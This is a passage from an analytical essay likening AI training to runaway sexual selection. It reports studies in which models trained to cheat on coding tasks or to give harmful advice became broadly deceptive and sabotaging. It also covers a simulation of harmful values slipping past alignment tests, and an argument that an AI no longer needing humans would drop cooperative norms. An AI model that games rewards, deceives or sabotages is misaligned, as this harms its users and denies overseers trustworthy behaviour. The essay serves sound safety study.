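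Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why the change was so broad. They trained models to give bad medical advice and found that they could confine the harm to medical advice only by penalizing changes in other areas. Being harmful in general fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable than being harmful only about medicine. It is also a simpler rule, so the result resembles the simplicity bias of smaller networks.

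The new character need not be bad. In another experiment by Betley's group, a model trained on nineteenth-century bird names answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic conditions. As their model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, it also began to deceive and sabotage in other tests. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider effects disappeared.

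These experiments support step 4, since nobody asked for malice or a nineteenth-century outlook. They also suggest that unspecified values are less arbitrary than a position on Lande's line. People who secretly sabotage code tend to be malicious in other ways too, and a model trained on human writing has learned that association. Someone who thought about what kind of author would write the training examples could have predicted the direction of the change, just as knowing about eyes helps predict that ornaments will be large.

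Most of these results concern what models say. Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, so a stated preference for owls may not affect much else. The sabotage in the Anthropic study is better evidence, because the model acted on what it had acquired.

### What training shares with runaway selection

| Part of the runaway mechanism | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
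| Selection doesn't distinguish between many preferences | Many sets of parameters fit the training data equally well |
| A preference spreads because offspring inherit it with a favoured trait | One update changes several behaviours that share parameters |
| A cost of choosing reduces the line to a point | Penalties, or training examples that test the preference |
| The preference changes which traits succeed | None while the objective is fixed |

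The first three parallels are fairly close. In Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder, a small penalty on large parameters made runs from different starting points converge, much as populations converge when choosing a mate slightly reduces fitness. The covariance, however, arises differently. Mating brings together the genes for a tail and the genes for preferring it, while two behaviours in a network change together because they share parameters.

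Imperfect tests can also let unwanted values through. In Eicher (2026), *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models carry "beliefs", each with a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. Models that do well on the test leave more copies. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, the share of beliefs that look good but are harmful starts at

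1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

This is 25 per cent when the test is useless and about 10 per cent when ρ is 0.8. Even at 0.8, some harmful beliefs became permanent in the simulations. Selecting more strongly for high scores hardly changed the final share, but combining better evaluators with tests that changed over time reduced it. The beliefs are only pairs of random numbers, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how common harmful values are in real models.

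Runaway selection escalates because of the feedback in the last row. Ordinary training lacks this feedback, since a network that comes to like owls doesn't make owls score any better. Without it, an accidental preference may persist, but there is no reason to expect it to grow.

But developers can create the feedback by letting models judge the answers that other models learn from. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a language model score its own answers, trained it on the ones it preferred, and repeated the process with the improved model as the judge. Over three rounds, its answers improved by an outside standard and more than doubled in average length. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so this doesn't show a runaway, but the mechanism for one was present because the same network held both the preference and the trait, and each round changed both.

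Such feedback does not require mating. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives a line of equilibria and a runaway condition like Lande's for signals that males use to threaten one another. To test for a runaway in AI, researchers could start many copies of a self-judging model with slightly different preferences and see whether the copies drift apart. Regular scoring by people would play the role of the fitness lost through choosing a mate, provided the scorers noticed the difference between a good answer and one that merely matched the model's preferences.

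### Whether moral norms converge

Even if some values depend on history, others might recur because every society needs them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that certain moral norms are stable strategies for cooperation, so any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt them. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, because a group without it would risk extinction. An AI could inherit such norms from human text or discover them for itself, but only independent discovery would be convergence.

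The animal evidence for her example is mixed. In 2016 José María Gómez and colleagues estimated that other meerkats cause nearly one in five meerkat deaths, yet meerkats are highly cooperative and in no danger of extinction. Even where the rule holds, it protects only members of the group. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their communities but sometimes kill their neighbours. A society of AI systems could likewise have excellent norms for its own members that didn't cover us.

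Sekatskaya limits her claim to agents for whom cooperation is mutually beneficial, and a standard calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and an agent that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5. The partner never cooperates again after being cheated. If w is the chance that another round follows, cooperating pays when

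3 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

which is true if w is at least 0.5. Now suppose that one agent becomes able to earn 2.5 per round without its partner's help. Cooperation pays for that agent only if w is at least 0.8, and if it can earn 3 or more alone, cooperation never pays. A norm that rests on mutual benefit, like any instrumental goal, lasts only while it is useful, so it would give people least protection from an AI that no longer needed them.

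Sekatskaya asks why a self-modifying AI wouldn't delete its moral sense. She compares this to taking a pill that would stop us caring about babies. Most of us would refuse the pill, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. Similarly, an AI that really valued people would choose to keep valuing them. She thinks this requires the AI to identify with its values instead of merely obeying them, and people to grant it legal rights.

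The argument about the pill is sound, and it fits Gallow's finding that even an agent with random desires has some bias towards keeping them. But the argument applies to every value, so an AI that cared only about high scores would also refuse a pill that made it care about people.
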